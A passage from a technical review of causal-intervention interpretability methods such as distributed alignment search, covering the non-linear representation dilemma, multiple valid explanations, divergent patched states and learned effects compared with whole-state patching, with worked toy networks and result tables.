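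A result near zero could still come from two contributions that cancel. The experiment with random weights makes that explanation unnecessary, because a similar direction appears in an MLP that cannot have learned to cancel anything. However, it does not rule out cancellation in the trained MLP. A search can succeed at a site whether or not the network uses it, which was also the difficulty with the control tasks in CausalGym.

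Inputs from outside the task could provide stronger evidence, since a pathway that is dormant on one set of inputs may be active on another. If the layer 8 MLP wrote to the position direction on some ordinary text, and later heads responded, GPT-2 would be using the pathway elsewhere. If the pathway stayed inactive across a large and varied sample, that would greatly strengthen the claim that the patch creates a signal the model never produces. Makelov and colleagues examined ordinary web text for the residual direction, looking at the passages that activated it most strongly or weakly.

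Later work has also tried to avoid the problem by choosing subspaces differently. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) divides the residual stream into subspaces whose values are as independent of each other as possible, without measuring the effect of a patch. Within the plane of h₁ and h₂, the values along (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2 are 0.71x and −0.71x. Each determines the other, so the method would avoid putting these two directions in different subspaces. But independence does not show which directions the output depends on. In the full toy network, h₁ and h₃ both equal x, so the method would put them in the same subspace, although the output does not depend on h₁.

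## Non-linear maps that fit almost any algorithm to a network

DAS rotates a state before it swaps coordinates, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows non-linear transformations. An alignment map is any invertible function that turns a state into new coordinates, which we then divide among the variables of the high-level causal model. We swap a variable as in DAS, but we use this map instead of the rotation, then apply the map's inverse to return to the original coordinates. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if this function can be as complicated as we like, nearly any algorithm fits nearly any network perfectly, whether or not the network works that way.

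### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem applies to any high-level model that solves a task and any network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, even if the list never ends. This holds for texts and digital images.
2. Two different inputs never produce the same state at any layer.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some state that leads to it.
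4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the high-level model's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network answers every input correctly.

Under these conditions, there is an alignment map with an IIA of 100%.

The conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random initial weights meets the second condition with probability 1. When they ran 1.28 million random inputs through one of their small trained networks, no two produced the same state. Some language models fail the third condition because they can never rank certain tokens first, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare in practice.

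### How the proof works

The two-neuron network answers True only if both inputs are 1, and its state is the input rotated by 20°. Suppose a high-level model has a variable D for whether the inputs differ, and answers True if they agree and the first input is 1. This model is right for all four inputs, but the network computes nothing like D, and no direction in its state has one value when the inputs differ and another when they agree.

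We now choose an alignment map that gives each input a code number and writes it into both coordinates.

| Input | Do the inputs differ? | State | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | no | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | yes | (−0.34, 0.94) | (2, 2) |
| (1, 0) | yes | (0.94, 0.34) | (3, 3) |
| (1, 1) | no | (0.60, 1.28) | (4, 4) |

The first coordinate identifies the whole input, so it also determines D, and we can assign it to D. With base (1, 0) and source (0, 0), copying D from the source makes the high-level model answer True, because the inputs now count as equal and the first is 1. In the network, copying the first coordinate gives (1, 3). No input has these coordinates, so we can choose which state they stand for. We choose (1.2, 0.9), where the network outputs 1.2 + 0.9 − 1.8 = 0.3, which means True. Once we do the same for the other 11 mixed pairs, giving each its own unused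 state, IIA is 100%.

The general proof extends this to an infinite list of inputs. Because there are more real numbers than inputs, every coordinate can hold a separate code for every input. Each answer also has more states leading to it than mixed combinations that need a state, so each combination can have its own. The proof builds the map layer by layer and uses the spare coordinates to keep the values of earlier variables. The map doesn't have to be continuous, so two almost identical states can receive completely different coordinates.

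The predicted answers come from the choices we made while building the map. The network only has to represent different inputs differently and be able to produce each answer. Its accuracy matters only when there is no patch or the patch leaves the state unchanged. This suggests a map could also make a network that fails the task appear to follow the algorithm.

### Three families of maps

The proof shows that a suitable map exists, but not that gradient descent can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps from three families, using the same cross-entropy loss as DAS and keeping the network frozen.

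The identity map leaves the neurons as they are, and a greedy search picks the neurons for each variable. The linear map is an orthogonal matrix, as in DAS. The non-linear map is a reversible network, or RevNet, which is a neural network with an exact inverse. A layer of this kind splits the state into two halves, u and v, and computes

u′ = u + F(v)

v′ = v + G(u′),

where F and G are ordinary small networks. To undo it, we compute v = v′ − G(u′) and then u = u′ − F(v). F and G do not have to be invertible themselves, so they can be as complex as we like. Adding layers or widening F and G makes the map more flexible.

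### Results on small networks

On the hierarchical equality task, the identity map generally did worst. With the rotation, the equality variables were much harder to locate in the third layer than in the first, as Geiger and colleagues had found. With a ten-layer RevNet, IIA was close to 100% in every layer. The apparent location of the variables therefore depended on the choice of map.

The most flexible map still scored above 80% in untrained networks. The objects in the test pairs were not in the map's training data, so memorising objects cannot explain the score. The RevNet had presumably learned to do part of the comparison itself.

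A second task gives a clearer test because the right answer is known. The input is three pairs of objects, and A, B and C record whether the first, second and third pairs match. The network should output "(A and B) or (B and C)", which is equivalent to "B and (A or C)". Sutter and colleagues trained one network to store "A and B" and "B and C" in its second layer, and another to store B and "A or C" there. They then froze each network and tested both algorithms on it. The table gives the approximate IIA from the second layer onwards.

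| Algorithm the network learned | Map | IIA of that algorithm | IIA of the other algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A and B) or (B and C) | Rotation | 100% | 75% |
| (A and B) or (B and C) | RevNet | 100% | almost 100% |
| B and (A or C) | Rotation | 100% | 65% |
| B and (A or C) | RevNet | 100% | 100% |

The rotation identifies the right algorithm both times, while the RevNet does not distinguish between the two algorithms. But the training had forced each variable into its own group of neurons, which is a special case of a linear subspace. The experiment therefore shows that a rotation works when a network stores the variables linearly, but not how well it would work if the network stored them another way.

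Even the RevNet could not fit the high-level model that stores the identity of the first object. Accuracy stayed near 50% with all three maps, and the RevNet did not get above 55% on the full set of 1.28 million training examples. When Sutter and colleagues trained it on only 1,000 examples, it exceeded 99% on those examples, so it could memorise a small set but could not fit a large one.

This is probably because the trained network places the states for inputs with the same equality values very close together. In a sample of third-layer states, the closest two that shared both equality values were 0.0003 apart, while the closest two that did not were 0.015 apart. A map has to stretch a difference of 0.0003 by a factor of about 3,000 to turn it into a difference of 1. The maps in the proof can do this for every pair, but the RevNet in the experiment apparently could not. A flexible map learned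 by gradient descent can therefore still fail to fit some algorithms, although the theorem covers all of them.

### Results on language models

Sutter and colleagues also used indirect object identification, in which the model has to name the person mentioned only once. The high-level model's one variable records which of the two names is repeated. They tested four Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest learn the task. They assigned half of the state's dimensions in a middle layer to the variable.

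With random weights, models of all four sizes reached an IIA of 100% under the RevNet. The largest model learned the task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer RevNet had near-perfect IIA at every checkpoint, including those before the model could do the task. RevNets with one or two layers reached near-perfect IIA only later in training, and the rotation came close only at the end. In one of five other training runs of the same model, the RevNet failed although the model had learned the task. Sutter and colleagues attribute the failure to poor training of the map.

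The rotation's IIA tracked the model's accuracy much more closely than the RevNet's did, but was sometimes higher. Sutter and colleagues take this to suggest that a linear map may also "learn the task". A rotation that swaps half of the state can use many directions, and DAS had already produced effects in untrained networks on CausalGym's grammar tasks. A less worrying explanation may also apply, which is that a patch can correct some of the model's own errors, as in Alpaca.

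### The dilemma

If we allow only rotations, we can use IIA to tell algorithms apart, but we assume that the network encodes its variables linearly, so a low score may mean only that the variable lies on a curved surface. Allowing any invertible map removes that assumption, but a high score is then no longer evidence for the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and see no principled way to choose a point between the two extremes.

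The same problem arose earlier with probes, and researchers never agreed on how powerful a probe should be. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case. They consider a linear map reasonable when there are grounds to expect a linear encoding. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh the map's accuracy against its complexity. Sutter and colleagues are tempted to treat the rotation's close match with the large model's accuracy as evidence of linear encoding, but say they cannot justify this formally.

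### Limiting the map

One direct response is to restrict the map. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines representations using linear maps that cannot lengthen any vector. A bound like this would exclude the 3,000-fold stretching needed to recover the first object. But these maps are linear, so the definition still depends on linear encoding.

Linearity may also be too weak a restriction. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some linear maps link causally unrelated features to imitate a variable. In one task, a map more flexible than a rotation made the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. But rotations failed to recover meaningful representations on tasks that needed more flexibility.

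The three-neuron network from the dispute over GPT-2 shows why a general linear map is riskier than a rotation. Swapping one coordinate changes the state by

(a · Δ) × c,

where a is the direction along which the map reads the coordinate, c is the direction along which the inverse map writes it, and Δ is the difference between the source and base states. In a rotation, a and c are the same. In a general linear map they only have to satisfy a · c = 1.

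We can therefore read from the disconnected neuron with a = (1, 0, 0) and write to both it and the dormant neuron with c = (1, t, 0), for any t. The inputs differ by (4, 0, 4) and the output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the patch raises the output by 8t. Setting t = 0.5 reproduces the source's output exactly, and t = 5 raises the output by 40. A rotation that mixes the same two neurons can raise it by at most 4.

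### Testing on unseen inputs

An alignment that depends on memorised inputs should fail on new ones. The main language-model experiment used different sentences for training and testing, but the same names could appear in both. When Sutter and colleagues used different names as well, the RevNet no longer found an alignment in the untrained model. In the trained model it still reached 100%, and the rotation's score remained fairly high. In their discussion, they mention only that the map fails on new names, but in their results it fails only in the untrained model.

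This makes new names a useful control for accidental structure, like the transfer tests in the Alpaca study, but they do not solve the whole problem. In the task with three pairs, the test set already used new objects, and the RevNet still fitted the wrong algorithm almost perfectly. Testing generalisation can detect a map that has memorised its inputs, but not one that has learned a general rule of its own.

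### Reasons to expect linear encoding

The dilemma would be less serious if we had a reason to assume linearity that did not come from interchange interventions. The architecture provides one. Attention heads and MLPs begin by normalising the state and multiplying it by a matrix, so they can read a concept stored along a direction without any further computation.

*How are linear representations learned?* (2026) studies how such directions arise during training. It measures, for example, whether the difference between "king" and "queen" is parallel to the difference between "man" and "woman". It also derives exact solutions for a minimal linear network. In realistic networks, this alignment can rise and fall during training and rarely becomes perfect. That supports linear encoding as an approximation, which may hold better for some concepts than for others.

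*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), which Geiger co-wrote, connects the problem to the question of which operations on a network may count as evidence that it implements an algorithm. It adds that no causal variable with a non-linear representation was then known in a pretrained large language model. Clear non-linear cases came from other systems, such as small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences. The circle for the days of the week lies in a plane that a linear map can isolate, so it is not a counterexample. But most searches have used linear maps, which would have missed a non-linear variable, so the lack of examples is only moderate evidence against such variables existing in these models.

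### Several explanations for one network

Even without flexible maps, a network can have many competing explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to test every candidate explanation. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes exclusive or (XOR), which is True when exactly one of two inputs is True.

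XOR has many equivalent formulas, such as "(A or B) and not (A and B)" and "(A and not B) or (B and not A)", which compute different intermediate values. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms, trying every group of neurons as a place for each intermediate value. They found 159 alignments with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm. They also searched in the other direction, first finding circuits, which are parts of the network that compute XOR by themselves, and then interpreting their neurons as logic gates. They found 85 circuits, with 45,543 interpretations in total.

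As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment. None of these alignments used a rotation, so restricting DAS to linear maps would not make its explanations unique.

Some of this competition is harmless. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, but the network may just hold several copies of a value. A more serious problem is that two different algorithms can both score 100%. However, XOR has only four distinct inputs apart from the added noise, so few interventions could separate the candidates. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, although the decline levelled off after four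 gates.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the definitions. Agreement between two models under all corresponding interventions does not by itself show where the network represents each variable, because an invertible change of coordinates preserves that agreement. A claim about location therefore needs an additional assumption about which coordinates belong together.

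Whether an explanation needs to be unique depends on its purpose. Méloux and colleagues note that several explanations may be acceptable if each lets us predict and control the network's behaviour. Physicists likewise use two formulations of classical mechanics that give the same predictions. If we want to know which algorithm the network runs, perfect IIA is not enough. Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest candidate would identify the right one, and they suggest requiring an explanation to pass several different kinds of test.

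### Safeguards in a study of mental spaces

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, used DAS with additional tests to try to answer this criticism. They gave language models short texts in which, for example, a cup is blue in reality but green in a painting. The cup has one colour in each "mental space", a linguistics term for a context such as a painting, belief, memory or hypothetical situation. They looked for a subspace that determines which mental space's colour the model reports.

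Their first safeguard is that DAS uses a linear subspace, so the theorem does not apply. The subspace's small size is probably more important. Sutter and colleagues swapped half the state, whereas Steele and colleagues needed at most four dimensions for full control.

The second safeguard is a baseline. In Qwen2.5-3B, they measured how often a patch switched the answer to the painting's colour.

| Patched subspace | Answers switched |
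|---|---|
| One random direction | 58.3% |
| Difference of means | 58.3% |
| One learned direction | 88.3% |
| Two learned dimensions | 96.7% |
| Four learned dimensions | 100% |

A random direction carries almost none of the difference between two states, so more than half of the headline score can be reached without the learned subspace. Steele and colleagues call this leakage and count only the margin above it, here about 42 percentage points. Subtracting leakage corrects the size of the effect, but it does not show whether a trained search could get the same margin without finding the model's mechanism, because the random direction was not trained.

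They also tested two predictions that they thought a mere fit would fail. One test used a rule that sends blue and green objects to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. In Qwen, a subspace trained to change the reported colour did so every time but never changed the recipient. A subspace trained to change the recipient also succeeded every time, but changed the reported colour in only 32% of cases. They conclude that the model uses separate subspaces for reporting a colour and for reasoning with it.

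This is weaker evidence than it seems. Two effect-seeking searches with different target words would probably find different directions even if neither reflected the model's own computation. DAS did this when CausalGym replaced the real answers with "dog" and "give". The result also comes from a single training run. It was less clean in Falcon3-3B, where the colour subspace changed the recipient in 49% of cases, and Pythia-2.8b could not apply the rule at all.

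The other prediction is that a subspace trained on one kind of space should work on others, for example from hypothetical situations to beliefs. Steele and colleagues measured this with a transfer index,

(rate across kinds − random rate) / (rate within a kind − random rate),

which is 0 if the subspace does no better than a random one of the same size and 1 if it works equally well on other kinds. They set 0.7 in advance as the threshold for a shared mechanism.

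| Model | Answers switched, same kind | Answers switched, other kinds | Transfer index (range over three runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 100% | 81–85% | 0.73 (0.67–0.78) |
| Pythia-2.8b | 100% | 92% | 0.89 (0.88–0.89) |
| Falcon3-3B | 100% | 79–84% | 0.71 (0.66–0.74) |

All three averages pass, although the ranges for Qwen and Falcon3 extend below the threshold. A subspace that had overfitted to hypothetical sentences would not pass. But the answers were the same four colours for every kind of sentence, so a subspace that only carried a colour to the output might also transfer.

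Another control makes that explanation less likely. When the source's painting had a different colour from the base's, the patched model switched to the colour of the base's own painting and gave the source's colour at most 13% of the time. The right answer was not in the source, so the patch had to make the model look it up in the base text. Steele and colleagues ran this control for paintings in three sizes of Qwen. They also cite their companion study of beliefs, in which a similar control never produced the source's colour in Qwen, Mistral or OLMo-2.

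The safeguards are enough to reject the charge that the map alone could have produced any result, but they are less conclusive evidence on whether the models normally select a space through this subspace. The checks that Steele and colleagues list in response to Sutter and colleagues do not include testing an untrained network, where a search can also find effects, or fitting a rival algorithm with the same number of dimensions.

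## Patched states that the network does not produce by itself

With a small linear subspace, the map can do little of the network's computation itself, but a linear patch can still put the network into a state that no input produces. In the three-neuron network, a patch created such a state, and the network gave the right answer through a neuron that is normally zero. Grant, Han and colleagues studied how common these states are and when they undermine an experiment's conclusions in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (2025).

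### Mixing two points on a circle

Suppose the states a network produces by itself lie on a circle of radius 1 centred at the origin. The base state is (0, 1) and the source state is (1, 0). Copying the first coordinate from source to base gives (1, 1), which is well outside the circle. Without patching, the network often produces a 1 in either coordinate, but never in both at once.

Grant and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates between natural states is guaranteed to give another natural state only if every combination of the coordinates' natural values is itself a natural state. If the natural states fill a convex shape (one without dents or holes), that shape must be a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes, which for DAS are the learned directions. Few sets of states are likely to have this shape, so we should expect most subspace patches to produce some unnatural states.

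### Measuring divergence

Grant and colleagues call a patched state divergent if it lies outside the natural distribution. Their main measure is the Earth Mover's Distance (EMD), the smallest average distance that the patched states would have to move to match the natural states. If the natural values are 0 and 4 and the patched values are 1 and 5, the EMD is 1. Two samples of natural states also differ a little, so Grant and colleagues subtract the EMD between natural states and the natural states that the intervention was meant to imitate.

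They tested three kinds of intervention, and all three produced states that diverged from the natural ones. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they added a difference of means to the state, and separately replaced the state with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it. In Alpaca, they used Boundless DAS. Their other measures included the distance to the nearest natural state and the distance from a flat surface fitted to the nearest natural states (local PCA distance).

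These experiments show that divergence occurs with more than one method, but three cases are too few to establish how often it occurs in general. EMD values are also hard to interpret. Grant and colleagues note that the layers with the lowest EMD were not always those where the two clouds looked most alike in a plot.

### Harmless divergence

Divergence is harmless if the output is insensitive to it, such as when it lies along a causally disconnected direction. A change from −1 to −3 just before a ReLU is also harmless, because the ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

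A less obvious case arises when two variables are correlated. Suppose coordinates a and b are either both about 1 or both about 3, and later layers use only the sign of b. Copying b = 1 into a state with a = 3 gives a combination that never occurs, but b is still positive, so the output does not change.

Whether divergence is harmless also depends on the claim being made. In their conference slides, Grant and colleagues contrast finding "a" computational pathway that does something with finding "the" pathway that does it. An unnatural state can support the first claim, since the pathway exists in the weights, but not the second.

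### A patch that wakes a silent unit

Divergence is pernicious if it activates hidden pathways, which are parts of the network that are inactive on natural states but influence the output after the patch. One of Grant and colleagues' constructed examples has a state of four numbers and a layer of three units:

unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄).

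The score is the sum of the three units, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural states. The mean of the A states minus the mean of the B states is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and the intervention adds this vector to each B state.

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
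| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B state after the patch: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state after the patch: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The patch turns both B states into A, so its success rate is 100%. But the first B state becomes A only through unit 3, which is zero on every natural state. The second becomes A through unit 1, exactly as the first natural A state does.

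Grant and colleagues then move the first patched state to the nearest mixture of natural A states, which is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). The score falls to zero, and they conclude that the unnatural activation had caused the flip. But this point is the average of the two A states, and the network does not classify it as A either. Moving the second patched state in the same way also makes that patch fail, although it had used only unit 1. Projecting patched states back towards natural ones can therefore lead researchers to reject an intervention that worked through the normal pathway.

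### Changes that appear in another context

A patch can also have a side effect that stays hidden until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third class, C, whose score is unit 3 plus a context value v, minus 1. On the four natural states, C wins only if v is above 1.25. After the patch on the first B state, unit 3 adds 0.5 to C's score, so C wins when v exceeds 0.75. A researcher who tested the patch only with v near zero would see the intended answer, A. With v at 1, the patched network would answer C, which no natural state produces in that context. They call this a dormant behavioural change and note that ruling it out would require testing every possible context.

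Hidden pathways can also arise without a silent unit. In another example from Grant and colleagues, the output is h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄, and h₁ and h₂ are equal on every input, so they always cancel. The base state (1, 1, 1, 1) has an output of 1, and the source state (3, 3, −1, −1) has an output of −1. Copying only h₂ from the source into the base gives (1, 3, 1, 1), whose output of −1 matches the source's. The network produces each of these coordinate values on some input, but the patch works by breaking the cancellation between h₁ and h₂. Grant and colleagues consider such exact cancellation unlikely in practical models.

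### The counterfactual latent loss

Their remedy comes from *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025), a method for comparing two networks. It learns a rotation for each network so that a value copied from one works in the other. Neuroscientists can often record a brain's activity but not intervene on it, so they have no patched output to train on. Grant therefore trained the rotations to make the patched state resemble a recorded one.

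The recorded state is called a counterfactual latent (CL) vector. Suppose a patch copies the value u of one variable from the source and leaves another variable at its base value, w. The CL vector is a state that the network produces by itself on an input for which the high-level causal model assigns u to the first variable and w to the second. If the patch has isolated the first variable, the patched state should resemble the CL vector.

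Grant's original loss compared entire states and used one matching state as the target. The later version averages all matching states in the dataset and compares only the causal dimensions, the coordinates assigned to the high-level variables. The full objective is

L = L_DAS + ε × Σᵢ [½‖zᵢ − cᵢ‖² − ½ cos(zᵢ, cᵢ)],

where zᵢ holds the patched state's coordinates for variable i, cᵢ holds the CL vector's coordinates for the same variable, and ε sets the weight of the new term. The squared distance penalises differences in length and direction, and the cosine penalises differences in direction alone. CDAS compares the patched run's output with a natural run's output, whereas the CL term compares states and never measures the effect of the patch.

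One weakness is that an average of natural states may be unnatural. The average of all points on a circle is its centre, which is not on the circle, and the average A state in the example above was not classified as A.

### Divergence and accuracy

Grant and colleagues tested the loss on artificial states with two meaningful dimensions and many dimensions of noise. In the meaningful dimensions, the states lay around a grid of ten points, one per class, with correlated noise around each point. They trained a small network to classify the states, then used DAS to search for the two dimensions.

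| Training objective | EMD along the meaningful dimensions | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 0.043 | 98.1% |
| CL loss only | 0.024 | 97.7% |

The CL loss reduced divergence by 44% and accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, a drop about the size of the reported uncertainty. The loss does not use the network's output, so in this setting, optimising for representations alone produced nearly as good an intervention as optimising for an effect on the output.

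They also tested whether an alignment carries over to classes it was not trained on. They divided eight of the classes into a closely spaced group and a widely spaced group, trained an alignment on one group, and tested it on the other. The CL loss gave a higher IIA than cross-entropy. In a regression over 30 trained alignments, divergence along the causal dimensions accounted for 73% of the variation in IIA. The 30 runs share datasets and differ in their training objectives, so this correlation does not establish that lower divergence caused the higher IIA.

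In Alpaca, adding the CL term to Boundless DAS on the price-comparison task again brought the patched states closer to the natural ones. The prices vary so finely that the dataset contained few matching states, so each intervention required a new prompt. Generating prompts is practical for a templated task but would be harder for ordinary text.

### Why a natural-looking state is not enough

Grant and colleagues caution that the loss reduces all divergence along causal dimensions, not just the pernicious kind, and that they cannot reliably distinguish pernicious divergence from the rest. A smaller EMD therefore does not guarantee that a patch avoids hidden pathways.

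In the three-neuron network, the restricted loss can fail to penalise such a state. With base 1 and source 5, patching along the disputed direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives the state (3, 2, 1), while the natural state for the value 5 is (5, 0, 5). Both have the value 3.54 along that direction, because a swap always gives the chosen coordinates the source's own values. The restricted loss is therefore at its minimum even though the dormant neuron has moved from 0 to 2. Grant's original loss includes this change because it measures the squared distance between the complete states, which is 24. Patching h₃ gives a distance of 16, but all of it comes from h₁, which the output ignores.

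In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested the link between distance and mechanism in language models. They planted hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could activate when an intervention pushed a later layer beyond its normal range. Liu and Chen switched the pathways off to identify which successful interventions had depended on them.

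A patched state that succeeds through the wrong mechanism does not necessarily lie further from natural states than a genuine success. On a task with "he" and "she", Liu and Chen found that it was further away in only 21% to 46% of random comparisons, using either nearest-neighbour or local PCA distance. Guessing would give 50%. They suggest that the planted pathways let small changes change the decision, whereas genuine successes often need larger ones. They chose the strength of these pathways themselves, so natural hidden pathways may behave differently.

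Looking at later layers worked better. The test reruns the patched network while keeping every later MLP neuron within the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the preference for that answer disappears. When individual neurons had left their normal range, the test ranked wrong-mechanism successes above genuine ones in 82% to 100% of comparisons. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was new, the figure fell to between 39% and 70% in the three larger models.

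Liu and Chen trained DAS in models with planted pathways that pushed individual neurons out of range. On the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of its successes got most of their effect from these pathways. In GPT-2, a penalty on unnatural activity in later layers cut this share from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. Accuracy fell more than in Grant and colleagues' artificial task, but most of the lost successes had probably used the wrong mechanism. When Liu and Chen also barred DAS from the main natural directions, at least 92% of its remaining successes on the pronoun task still depended on the planted pathways.

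In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard interventions relied heavily on neurons outside their normal range, which suggests that the most visible kind of hidden pathway is rare. But when planted pathways kept each neuron within its range, the same check caught at most 2.6% of the successes that used the wrong mechanism. The check is therefore weak evidence about unnatural combinations of individually normal activations.

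### Why experiments need unnatural combinations

Avoiding every unnatural state would also rule out useful experiments. If two variables always change together, we cannot tell from natural inputs which one affects the answer. We have to change one while holding the other fixed, and that creates a combination the network has never produced. Measuring a direct effect already requires such combinations.

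Controls can address some of the concern even when the patched states are unnatural. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examines how Gemma 3 produces its stated confidence. Its interventions moved the states by similar amounts at two neighbouring token positions but had markedly different effects on stated confidence. General disruption from unusual states would not explain that difference, although a hidden pathway at one of the positions could.

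The CL loss cannot replace such experiments, because it requires a natural state with the right combination of values. No such state exists for RAVEL's patched Paris, whose country is Japan but whose continent is still Europe.

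## Learned effects measured against whole-state patching

Grant and colleagues test a patch by comparing the patched state with natural ones. In a November 2026 preprint, Tanyel and Ayvaz instead compare the patch's effect with that of whole-state patching at the same site. Whole-state patching involves no training, so its effect comes entirely from the network and the inputs. Patching a learned direction often has a larger effect, even though the direction is only one part of the state. On CausalGym, for example, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz ask whether this excess comes from the network or from the objective used to train the direction.

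### How a part can exceed the whole

To first order, which means treating the later layers as linear, patching along a direction d changes the log odds by (w · d)(d · Δ), where w is again the gradient of the log odds and Δ the difference between the two states. Averaged over pairs of inputs, the effect is

dᵀMd, where M = average of ½(wΔᵀ + Δwᵀ).

Here wΔᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is wᵢΔⱼ. Averaging it with its transpose makes M symmetric without changing dᵀMd for any d. The largest effect of any single direction is then M's largest eigenvalue, and the corresponding eigenvector gives that direction. The smallest effect is the smallest eigenvalue, and every value in between is the effect of some direction.

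Whole-state patching changes the log odds by w · Δ, which averages to the trace of M, the sum of its diagonal entries. The trace also equals the sum of dᵀMd over any full set of perpendicular directions. To first order, the effects of patching along each direction therefore add up to the effect of patching the whole state. In this approximation, patching one direction has a greater effect than patching the whole state exactly when the effects of the other directions sum to a negative number.

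Suppose a concept changes only the first coordinate, so Δ = (1, 0), while the output depends equally on both coordinates, so w = (1, 1). Then M has rows (1, ½) and (½, 0), and eigenvalues 1.207 and −0.207.

| What we patch | Change in the state | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| The concept's direction, (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| The best direction, (0.924, 0.383) | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
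| The direction perpendicular to it | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |
| The gradient's direction, (0.707, 0.707) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |

The best direction lies halfway between Δ and w. Patching along it has a larger effect than patching the whole state because it also moves the second coordinate, on which the two inputs do not differ. The perpendicular direction moves that coordinate back by the same amount, which is the only reason its effect is negative. This explains both effects without supposing that the network contains an opposing mechanism or that the best direction isolates the concept more cleanly.

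If the gradient is (0, 1) instead, whole-state patching has no effect, but patching along the direction halfway between the two vectors moves the state by (0.5, 0.5) and has an effect of 0.5. The first coordinate is causally disconnected and the second is dormant, so this has the form of the illusion Makelov and colleagues described.

Both examples follow one formula. If θ is the angle between Δ and w, the best direction has

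½(1 + 1/cos θ)

times the effect of the whole state. The ratio is 1.207 at 45° and 3.38 at 80°, and it grows without limit as the angle approaches 90°, where the whole-state effect vanishes. The formula also holds for many pairs if they share one gradient direction. Without a shared direction, the best direction can fall short of the whole. With two pairs that need perpendicular directions, a single direction can reach only half of the average effect.

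Maximising the effect selects the top eigenvector, whereas aiming for a target effect can select any direction that produces it, and there may be several. In the table, the concept's direction and the gradient's direction both have an effect of exactly 1, but the gradient's direction moves a coordinate that the concept doesn't change. Matching the target effect therefore removes the excess but doesn't identify the concept's direction.

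### Directions just before the output

The comparison is simplest at the final layer's state at the last token, the last state before the output. Copying this state has exactly the total effect, as copying a whole layer does. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained single directions there on 90 tasks in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They excluded combinations with too few test pairs or no clear total effect, which left 1,168 cases.

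DAS trained with cross-entropy produced an effect larger than the total effect in 1,103 of these cases. Its median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times the total effect, depending on the model. Training from the same random starts with a squared error, (effect of the patch − total effect)², calculated for each pair, gave effects that differed from the total effect by a median of 3.0%. The CDAS loss, which matches the source run's output probabilities, gave median effects of 0.91 to 1.06 times the total effect.

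| Tasks | Cases | Cross-entropy: multiple of the total effect | Squared error: distance from the total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalGym | 404 | 2.79 | 2.4% |
| CausalGym agreement, only number changed | 84 | 1.56 | 1.1% |
| Other grammar tasks | 210 | 1.61 | 4.0% |
| Sentiment templates | 118 | 3.35 | 8.4% |
| Real review sentences | 28 | 3.78 | 2.5% |
| RAVEL | 270 | 2.35 | 3.7% |
| Indirect object identification, one pair of names | 27 | 1.80–1.82 | 0.4–0.5% |
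| Indirect object identification, many pairs of names | 27 | 0.16–0.20 | 79–83% |

The theory explains these results well. In tasks with only two answers, the median angle between the average change in the state and the gradient was 79.7°, so the best direction should have about 3.3 times the total effect. The angle measured only on the training pairs predicted the largest effect of a single direction on new pairs, with a median error of 2.1% to 5.6% in thirteen of the models. DAS with cross-entropy typically reached 76% to 97% of that maximum.

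The last row of the table also fits the theory. When the answers involve many different names, the pairs need different directions, so one direction can't work for all of them. With 16 dimensions, DAS exceeded the total effect in all 27 of these cases.

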